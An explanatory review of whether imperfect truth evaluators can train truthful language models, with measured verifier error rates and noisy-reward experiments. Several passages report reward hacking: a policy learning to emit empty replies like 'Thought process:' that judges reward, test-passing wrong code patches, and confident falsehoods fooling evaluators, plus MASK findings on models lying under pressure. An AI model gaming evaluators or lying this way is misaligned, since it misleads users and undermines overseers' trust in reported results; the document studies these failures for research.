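# Is a mostly accurate truth evaluator enough to train a truthful language model?

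## What is a truth evaluator, and what would "good enough" mean?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. This first round of training teaches it what people tend to write, including many false things. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reproduces some false answers from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020: humans typically use 10% of their brain, and whoever smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck.

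Developers can try to make a language model more truthful by training it further with a truth evaluator, which judges the model's outputs so that the training can favour the ones that pass. The evaluator may be a person who reads the answers, a program that compares them with an answer key, or another language model instructed to judge them. Research papers call it a verifier, a judge or a reward model, depending on how it works. The model being trained is called the policy.

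Every truth evaluator makes mistakes. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so nobody can specify a mechanism that never errs. The open question is how those mistakes affect the model during training, and whether a mostly accurate evaluator still produces a truthful model. Most of the controlled evidence comes from mathematics and computer code, because researchers can check correctness there, so applying it to claims about history, medicine or the news is an extrapolation.

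### Truthful and honest

A model is truthful to the extent that what it says is true, and honest to the extent that what it says matches what it believes. In a call for research proposals on the subject, Owain Evans gives the example of a model that believes the Earth is flat. The model is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it answers "round" because that does better on science quizzes.

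People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so researchers use substitutes for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that answer under a prompt that gives it a reason to. Across 27 models from 2025 or earlier, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues complain that developers often report truthfulness scores as if they measured honesty.

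A truth evaluator compares a statement with the world, or with its own picture of the world. It does not check whether the policy believes the statement. Training on its verdicts therefore aims at truthfulness, and may or may not also produce honesty. It can even work against honesty, because when the policy has a fact right and the evaluator has it wrong, the reward goes to a statement the policy does not believe. The policy can earn that reward by making the false statement without believing it, or by coming to believe it, which Evans and colleagues warn can happen to systems under pressure to be honest.

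A model can be truthful without being knowledgeable. A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, so a truthfulness score means little unless we also know how often the model answers.

### From a verdict to changed behaviour

Suppose a training question asks when the Berlin Wall fell, the policy writes "1989", and the evaluator accepts the answer. The training software turns this verdict into a reward, usually 1 for accept and 0 for reject. An update then adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that "1989" becomes slightly more likely. If the policy had written "1991" and the evaluator had accepted it, the update would have reinforced that answer just as strongly, and no later step would have checked the verdict.

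The same weights produce all of the policy's answers, so an update on one question also shifts its answers to others. They shift towards whatever the accepted answers have in common, which may be accuracy, as intended, but could also be a tone of voice.

Developers use verdicts in three main ways, all of which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers in textbook detail.

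- Filtering. The policy writes many answers, the developers throw away those that the evaluator rejects, and the policy trains to imitate what remains. The technical name is rejection sampling.
- Ranking. The developers pair a better answer with a worse one to the same question and train the policy to favour the better one. Here the policy also learns from the answers it should avoid.
- Reinforcement learning. The policy keeps writing new answers during training, the evaluator scores them as they come, and each round of scores changes the policy that writes the next round.

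A filter judges answers that the policy wrote before the update. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator judges answers that its own earlier verdicts helped to shape, so the policy can drift towards the kinds of answer on which the evaluator is least accurate. Real projects mix the methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did so to build its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning with rule-based checks. It then filtered the resulting model's answers and combined them with other material in a training set of about 800,000 examples. After that, it used more reinforcement learning, with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

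Many of the experiments on evaluator error use one form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy can be expected to do. GRPO drops the critic and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one training step into four parts: sample a group of answers, score each one, normalise the scores within the group, and update the policy. The normalised score is the answer's advantage:

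advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Cai and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers per question in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If the evaluator accepts three of the eight, for example, the average reward is 0.375, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

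So GRPO reinforces an answer most strongly when it is the only one accepted. On a question that the policy almost never gets right, that answer may well have been accepted by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including falsehoods. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for moving far from a reference model, but these limits weaken the effect of correct rewards as well as mistaken ones.

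### Two rates and three kinds of mistake

An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. It can accept a false output (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). Two rates describe it. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of true outputs that it accepts. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of false outputs that it accepts. Subtracting one from the other gives Youden's index:

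J = TPR − FPR

A perfect evaluator has J = 1, while one that cannot tell true from false has J = 0, whether it flips a coin or accepts everything. If J is negative, the evaluator accepts falsehoods more often than truths. With rewards of 1 and 0, true outputs receive an average reward of TPR and false outputs receive an average of FPR. GRPO compares answers only with each other, so the training signal depends on the gap between these averages, which is J. Rad and colleagues show that a positive gap can be enough for learning when the errors are random.

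A random error occurs independently at each judgement. For example, a human rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might click "false" by accident, then accept the same sentence an hour later. A persistent error recurs whenever the evaluator judges the same output. If an answer key gives 1968 for the first Moon landing, an evaluator that relies on the key will always reject "1969" and accept "1968", but its other verdicts won't change.

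A systematic error is a persistent error tied to a recognisable feature of the output. An evaluator that absorbed popular misconceptions from the web will accept the claims about 10% of the brain and the mirror, along with many similar claims. The feature they share is that many people believe them. Other such features are length and a confident tone. Checking software can also make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

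The policy cannot learn to exploit a random error, because nothing about an answer predicts it. A wrong date in an answer key mostly teaches the policy one wrong date. An error tied to a feature of the answers is worse, because the policy can carry that feature over to questions the evaluator never saw. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call any error that depends on the question and the answer "systematic". They point out that TPR and FPR stay fixed throughout training under random error but can move under systematic error, because the policy may learn to trigger the mistakes or avoid them. TPR and FPR measured before training may therefore not hold for the answers the policy gives later.

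### What "95% accurate" leaves open

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and it depends on which answers the evaluator has to judge. If the questions are so hard that only 5% of the policy's answers are true, an evaluator that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

Stating the two rates rules out that trick. Let TPR be 0.95 and FPR 0.05, so that the evaluator is right 95% of the time on any mix of true and false outputs. There is still the question of how much of what it accepts is true. Write t for the share of the policy's outputs that are true. True and accepted outputs make up t·TPR of the total, false and accepted ones (1 − t)·FPR, and so:

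share of truth among accepted outputs = t·TPR / (t·TPR + (1 − t)·FPR)

For 2,000 answers, this works out as follows.

| Share of answers that are true (t) | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Truth among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,140 | 40 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The evaluator has the same TPR and FPR in every row. Almost all the answers it accepts for training are true on easy questions, but half or more are false on hard ones, where the policy has the most to learn. To bring the share of accepted answers that are true back to 97% at t = 0.05 with the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%. Holding these rates constant probably makes the evaluator look better than it would be in practice, since some of the evidence that Gupta and Joshi collect suggests that real evaluators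 err more on hard questions.

J does not solve this problem. An evaluator with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of zero has the same J, 0.90, as the evaluator in the table, yet everything it accepts is true, however hard the questions are. When developers filter answers to build a clean training set, the FPR matters far more than the TPR, because they can replace a true answer that was rejected by sampling more answers.

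The effect of the 50% figure on the policy depends on how developers use the evaluator's verdicts. If they filter answers, a set that is half true still has ten times the policy's original 5% share of true answers. Ranking does less obvious damage. Suppose developers draw answers two at a time at t = 0.05 and keep the pairs on which the two verdicts differ. Only about one kept pair in 700 ranks a falsehood above a truth, but about half contain two falsehoods, one of which the evaluator accepted. These pairs are noise if the evaluator errs at random, but if it errs systematically, they train the policy to produce the feature that fools it.

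The value of t also rises as the policy improves on a set of questions, so a smaller share of the accepted answers are false. If the developers then switch to harder questions, t falls again.

### Where the question came from

Evans and colleagues proposed training on verdicts about truth in 2021, before most of the experiments on it, as part of an argument for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness. They noted that reinforcement learning from people's reactions would produce falsehoods wherever people failed to penalise them. They proposed that careful human evaluators give the feedback instead, using clear criteria such as scientific accuracy. They also recognised that an evaluator may mark a false statement as true out of malice or because the statement is complex. One remedy they discussed was a panel of AI evaluators built independently by different developers. Voting would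 largely cancel out biases peculiar to one evaluator, but not biases common to all of them.

In October of the same year, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed an evaluator that needs no human labels, only a supply of questions, in a short LessWrong post titled *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*. One copy of a model answers the questions, a second copy judges whether the answers are truthful, and the first is trained to pass more often. He called the scheme extremely naive and expected little from it. He thought the model would probably adapt its style to look more truthful to itself, and he wondered whether any real gain would extend beyond the training questions. A commenter replied that fine-tuning on the accepted answers would work without reinforcement learning, which again uses the evaluator as a filter. Another commenter had heard of similar, mostly unpublished experiments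 that did help, but had no citations.

Hilton wrote *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) while working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that consulted the web to answer questions. He expected that optimising for human judgements would go a fairly long way towards truthful models in the short term, but reported that the approach was already showing signs of breaking down with WebGPT.

Hilton also put numbers on the goal, which is rare in this literature. His target concerns negligent falsehoods, a term from *Truthful AI* for statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. In ordinary use, 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers without special knowledge of the system should be unable to get the model to produce one within ten exchanges of messages. He called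 the figures indicative.

### Three standards of "good enough"

Much of the apparent disagreement about imperfect evaluators comes from people holding them to different standards.

The lowest standard is that the model is more truthful after training than before. An evaluator can meet this standard while making many mistakes, as the filtered set that went from 5% true to 50% suggests. A rising reward isn't enough to show improvement, because it shows only that the evaluator accepts more of the model's outputs. The reward would also rise if the model had merely learned the style ryan_greenblatt worried about. Measuring improvement therefore requires an audit, in which a source more reliable than the training evaluator checks a sample of outputs.

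A stricter standard is parity, meaning that the model becomes as truthful as a perfect evaluator would have made it. Experimenters test this by training one copy of a model with a flawed evaluator and another with a correct one, then comparing the two. They can do this in arithmetic or coding because a nearly perfect evaluator exists there, which is a large part of why the evidence comes from those fields. Most factual claims have no such evaluator. A model trained on noisy verdicts may also reach the same level with extra training, and whether that counts as parity depends on who pays for that training.

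The standard that matters to users is whether the remaining falsehoods are rare and harmless enough for them to rely on the model. Hilton's target is a version of this standard. The threshold varies with the use. According to Evans and colleagues, people may want more from a system that gives legal information than from one that recommends television programmes. Because an average is not enough to judge reliability, Evans and colleagues would look at both how often a system states negligent falsehoods and how bad they get in the worst case, which requires deliberately searching for questions that make it fail.

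Parity is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliance. Rad and colleagues point out that, in their model of the training process, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the policy already produces sometimes, so even a perfect evaluator cannot teach it a fact that it never states. Parity is not necessary because a model that answers a narrow range of questions and declines the rest may be safe to depend on, even though a better evaluator would have taught it more.

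An evaluator that meets the improvement standard may still be useless for checking whether the model has met the reliance standard. Suppose a model reaches Hilton's 99.9% and makes 100,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The evaluator with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 rejects 95 of the false claims, but it also rejects 4,995 true ones, so fewer than one in fifty of the claims it rejects are false.

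## What mistakes do today's truth evaluators make?

Few real evaluators have a measured TPR and FPR like the 0.95 and 0.05 used above. Researchers more often publish a single percentage, and similar percentages may measure different things. One may be the share of correct answers that an evaluator rejects, and another may be the share of rejected answers that are correct.

### Comparison with a reference answer

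The simplest evaluator for mathematics extracts the final answer from the policy's output and uses hand-written rules to check whether it equals the one in an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers of this kind in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, 78% on a harder dataset, and less than 60% in general science.

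When a checker rejects a correct answer, the answer usually differs from the key only in form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. These errors are systematic because the program applies the same rule to the same notation every time. They are worst where answers can take many forms. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a stronger language model considered correct.

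*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai and colleagues, gives mathematics checkers a false negative rate of up to 38%, but that number is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. It comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which two language models re-examined 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected and agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 correct answers and 224 wrong ones, and rejects 14% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones. Then 140 of its 364 rejections, or 38.5%, are mistaken. The *TinyV* result is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' measurement that 86% of correct answers are accepted.

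The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels, but 16.4% of them were actually right. The equivalence check had wrongly rejected some, and others were missing from an incomplete key.

### Tests for computer code

For code, the evaluator runs the program against a set of tests. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors are persistent.

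*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports the best-known measurement. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Other papers quote the first version as finding that 25–28.5% of tasks accept a wrong patch. The November 2026 version compares the behaviour of every passing patch with that of the official fix. This lowered the main figure from 28.6% to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks previously counted as accepting a wrong patch, the only passing patches were correct. In R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks built for training, between two and four of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

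With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the SWE-bench figure rose to 57.8%, or to 32.0% when the attacker could not see part of the official fix. The tests were the same in each case, so the percentage depends on the attacker. It is the share of tasks on which a given attacker finds at least one wrong patch that passes, and it is weak evidence of how often the tests accept a wrong patch from a model that is trying to fix the bug.

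Rajan has better evidence on that question. Developers had trained a coding agent on patches that passed their tests, and Rajan ran 873 of these beside the official fixes. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed the differences, considered most of them harmless, and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% for a newer set from Nvidia. No person checked these labels, so the rates are only as accurate as the reviewing models.

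Tests also reject correct work, and perhaps more often. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks by having models write patches that followed the task statement but differed from the official fix in some detail. On 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected a patch that at least one of the two auditing models judged correct. Errors can remain even after extensive repairs. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan later found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

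### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads a question, an answer and usually a reference answer, then writes a verdict. Recent judges are very accurate on short answers when they have a reference. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5 matched exact checking on 99.3% of about 70,000 answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98–100% agreement between a judge and a human annotator on factual questions. A judge in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) was somewhat less accurate, at 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones.

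Truth evaluators agree with humans less often when an answer needs more interpretation, and they can be either too lenient or too strict. On open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the evaluator in *BLUEX v2* (2026) agreed with one human grader on 89.5% of 200 decisions and with another on 87.0%, and most of its errors were accepting wrong answers. The evaluator in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded answers about statutes, was too strict. The paper's published counts imply that it rejected 15% of the answers that humans called correct and accepted 3% of those they called wrong. Some of the rejected answers were true but less specific than the official one.

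*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference assign low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. It also cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers.

Language-model judges can do badly even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report a measurement by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. That gives J ≈ 0.50 for the language model and J ≈ 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

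Cai and colleagues also cite a false positive rate of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges, but it comes from tests using responses with no content, not ordinary wrong answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges the correct reference answer alongside a response such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". The 35% is the highest rate they report for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on responses made only of punctuation. The 66.8% is the rate at which General-Verifier, a small model trained for checking, accepted a blank space on one mathematics dataset. On VerifyBench, a human-labelled test for judges, GPT-4o judged 94% of the answers correctly.

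Accepting empty answers is a clear systematic error, and asking the evaluator again does not reliably help. The open model Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses 66.8% of the time on average. When Zhao and colleagues had it reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, it still accepted 50.9%. The same change raised the acceptance rate of a smaller version of the model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Using several different judges helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that a specialised judging model had given on answers to health questions. Three general language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two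 independent votes. These shared errors weaken the case for the panel of evaluators that Evans and colleagues discussed.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A biography can be mostly true and still contain a serious falsehood, so a single verdict on the whole text is too coarse. Claim-checking pipelines instead split the text into claims and check each one against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, which breaks a text into short "atomic" facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, drops facts irrelevant to the question, and has a language model run several Google searches on each remaining fact before judging it. VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), extracts only claims that a search could verify, leaving out opinions and advice, and compares each with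 search results.

Suppose a policy writes this biography: "Rosalind Franklin was a chemist born in London in 1920. Her X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA, and she shared the 1962 Nobel Prize for that discovery." The last claim is false, because Franklin died in 1958 and the prize went to Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins. An error-free pipeline could extract five claims (chemist, London, 1920, the images, the prize), find support for four, and score the text at 80%.

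Errors can begin when a language model extracts the claims. It might split the last claim into "the discovery earned the 1962 Nobel Prize" and "Franklin shared the prize". The score then rises to five out of six, or 83%, although the text is the same. If the model keeps only the first half, the false claim is never checked and the text scores 100%. If it doesn't replace "she" with Franklin's name, the next step has no name to search for.

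The retrieval step may then miss the evidence. A search about Franklin's birthplace could return pages on her DNA work that never mention where she was born. FActScore and VeriScore count a claim without evidence as unsupported, so the pipeline would reject a true claim. This probably happens most often with obscure people, because less has been written about them.

Even with the right page, the model that compares the claim with the evidence can misjudge the claim. A page may give Franklin's birthplace as Notting Hill, so judging the claim requires knowing that Notting Hill is in London. A page about the 1962 prize may discuss her contribution alongside the three winners, and the model may treat this as support for the false claim.

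Most of these errors are likely to be persistent, because an evaluator that rechecks a claim will usually find the same gap in Wikipedia or the same search results. The errors are systematic when the gaps are concentrated in particular topics, or when many websites repeat the same misconception.

The reported accuracy of these pipelines can be misleading. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version estimates FActScore with an error below 2%, but that is the error in a model's average score over many biographies, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. In training, each biography gets its own reward, so errors on individual claims matter. Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 individual facts. They re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was wrong on at least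 7% of all the facts and the crowd workers on at least 21%.

### Human raters

People do better than those crowd workers when they have clear criteria. The two graders in *BLUEX v2* used a rubric and agreed on 94.5% of decisions. They could still both be wrong on some of those decisions, since two people can share a misconception.

Human raters make both random and persistent errors. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes variation in human ratings to lapses of attention, differences in how people read the item, and forcing raters to choose one answer when more than one is reasonable. Lapses are close to random error, while a difference in reading recurs whenever the same rater sees the same item.

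Guerdan and colleagues' experiments concern toxic language, which people disagree about more than they do about dates, but some factual claims are also open to interpretation. If a policy writes that Franklin "discovered the structure of DNA", one rater may accept it as a fair summary and another may reject it. Averaging their ratings does not produce a correct label, so developers who test judges against such labels may choose the wrong one. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' comparisons, the judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. A policy that learned to persuade the raters would add further errors.

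### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Another kind of evaluator is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence) to predict whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported average accuracies of 71% to 83% for an early probe, depending on the language model.

Features unrelated to truth can cause a probe to make errors. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) cites work showing that changes as simple as negating a sentence can affect what probes detect. Even an ideal probe may return "true" for a misconception that the model has learned, so probes may be more useful for checking honesty than truthfulness.

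### A political lean in evaluators trained on facts

Fulay and colleagues tried to build evaluators that reward only truth, but the evaluators ended up with a political lean. The evaluators were reward models trained on pairs of true and false statements from four sources: TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out falsehoods; FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia; SciQ, a set of science questions; and 4,000 plain facts and falsehoods written by language models. The researchers used each source to train three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, giving twelve combinations. Each evaluator then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair.

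In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left. The evaluators favoured the left-leaning side on labour unions and renewable energy, but the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training data probably explains little of this political lean. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other sets, and removed it before training. They also tested whether style was responsible, using a simple model that sees only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result there, but not on the other three sets. The larger models may have learned political associations from their pretraining text. Alternatively, GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements used in the test,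 may have made one side sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Many of the political statements are opinions with no correct verdict, so the study does not give an error rate. The lean is worrying because it appeared on material unlike the training data, so a developer who tested these evaluators only on more science questions would not have found it.

### Error rates on a fixed set of outputs

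Nearly all the figures above come from outputs that researchers collected once and then labelled. Training changes a model's outputs, and there is good evidence that the evaluator's error rates change as a result. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers when a stronger model writes them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without reference answers. Its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger, and it rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% on the easiest. Most of these results compare different models, so they only suggest how error rates would change as a single policy trains.

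Zhao and colleagues discovered that judges accept empty answers when a model they were training started to reply with little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding it. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scores 94.3% on VerifyBench. Hardly any answers in an ordinary test are this empty, so a judge can wrongly accept nearly all of them without losing much accuracy.

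## Why can training succeed when the evaluator errs at random?

The judge that rewarded empty answers failed because the policy learned to produce a kind of output that the judge nearly always accepted. When errors are random, no kind of wrong answer is consistently accepted, so training can succeed even if the evaluator errs often, though it takes more samples.

### Why truth still earns more

Let c be 1 if an output is true and 0 if it is false. True outputs earn TPR on average and false ones FPR, so one formula covers both:

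expected reward = FPR + J·c

An evaluator with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 pays every output 0.20 on average, and pays true outputs another 0.60. GRPO removes the first part when it subtracts the group's average. The second part is what a perfect evaluator would pay, scaled down from 1 to 0.60. So truth earns more than falsehood whenever J is positive. (The constant does matter if the policy can decline to answer, because a false guess now earns 0.20 instead of nothing.)

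Some updates still go wrong, because this evaluator accepts one false answer in five. But if the model gives each answer to the Berlin Wall question 100 times, the evaluator rewards "1989" about 80 times and "1991" about 20 times. The same algebra applies to history and arithmetic, as long as the errors are random.

### What the errors cost

Random errors make the training signal harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose half the policy's answers are true and the evaluator flips each correct verdict with probability p, so that J = 1 − 2p. The evaluator then accepts half the answers whatever p is, and in a large group every advantage is +1 or −1.

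Each answer moves the weights partly in a direction that true answers have in common and partly in a direction specific to that answer. After n answers, the common parts add up to about J·n, because the flipped verdicts cancel some of the correct ones. The specific parts point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about √n. The ratio of the common total to the specific total is therefore about J√n, and n has to grow as 1/J² to keep it constant. Compared with an evaluator that makes no errors, training needs about 2.8 times as many samples when 20% of verdicts are flipped, 6 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, J is zero, so no number of samples is enough.

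These figures are rough, and they are worse for hard questions. If only 5% of the answers are true and the evaluator flips 20% of its labels, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 10, because more than 80% of the accepted answers are false.

Learning theorists knew the general result long before language models existed. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird proved that a learner can learn from randomly flipped labels as long as fewer than half are flipped. The number of examples in their bound also grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the probability that a label is flipped. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, let the two error rates differ and required only that they add up to less than 1, which means that J must be positive. These results concern learners that receive a set of labelled examples. A policy in reinforcement learning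 also changes which answers the evaluator sees next, so its whole course of training needs a separate analysis.

### The course of a training run

Rad and colleagues provide such an analysis for GRPO. Write w for the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, η for the learning rate, and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, their equation is:

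rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

The term J/σ is the average gap in advantage between true and false answers. One factor of w(1 − w) appears because GRPO needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a small change in the weights barely changes a probability close to 0 or 1. Learning is therefore slow on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

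Apart from the minus sign, every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way w moves. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move. If J is negative, training drives the policy towards wrong answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, and that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. This 1/J scaling describes the average path. The 1/J² above describes how many samples are needed to keep fluctuations around that path equally small relative to the signal.

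They tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They chose at random, separately for each verdict, whether it would be wrong, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0, and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

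The experiment confirms the reversal around zero, although the collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly complete. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a model's answers may run past the length limit as it gets worse. The training software gives those answers no reward, even if they were heading towards a correct program, which would push the real J below −0.1.

The evidence that noise leaves the outcome unchanged is much weaker. When training stopped, the model at J = 0.7 had gained 5.8 points, while the model trained with correct verdicts had gained 8.0. Noise could have caused this gap by slowing learning or by limiting how much the model could eventually gain, and the runs were too short to distinguish the two.

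J doesn't fully determine the speed either. Rad and colleagues compared two evaluators with J = 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model trained with it reached 16.0%. The other accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones, and the model trained with it reached 14.6%. In the equation, the speed depends on J/σ, which at the model's initial success rate is more than twice as large for the first evaluator as for the second.

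The claim about the outcome also depends on leaving out GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiments. With the penalty on, training settles where its effect balances that of the rewards. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the policy settles with a larger share of wrong answers.

The most important assumption is that error rates are uniform within each class, so the evaluator accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Suppose instead that it accepts 80% of true answers, 95% of confidently worded falsehoods and 5% of other falsehoods. If one falsehood in ten is confidently worded, the overall FPR is 14% and J is 0.66. But a confident falsehood is rewarded more often than a true answer, and J will fall below zero as the policy learns to produce such falsehoods. Most errors that researchers have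 found in real evaluators are persistent or systematic, so this assumption limits the result far more than the exact error rate does.

### An experiment with flipped test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the cost of random errors at many different rates. They trained Qwen3 8B, a larger open model, on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each. They used 374 exercises for training and 90 for validation. The model wrote 16 programs per exercise, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. Before computing the rewards, the researchers flipped some test results in one of four patterns:

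- each test result separately;
- all three results of a single program;
- the results of a single test for all 16 programs;
- every result for all 16 programs at once.

They drew new flips each time an exercise came up, so no error persisted. They scored the trained models with the correct test results. Most runs used the last pattern, flipping the whole group. The table gives the average of two evaluations near the end of training.

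| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean training (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
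| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stays within 1 point with up to 20% flips and reaches 2 points at 30%. At 40%, performance clearly drops. But the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of almost 3 points at 20%. They also cover only the variation between training runs. Plesner and colleagues scored every run on the same 90 exercises, and different exercises might have produced different results.

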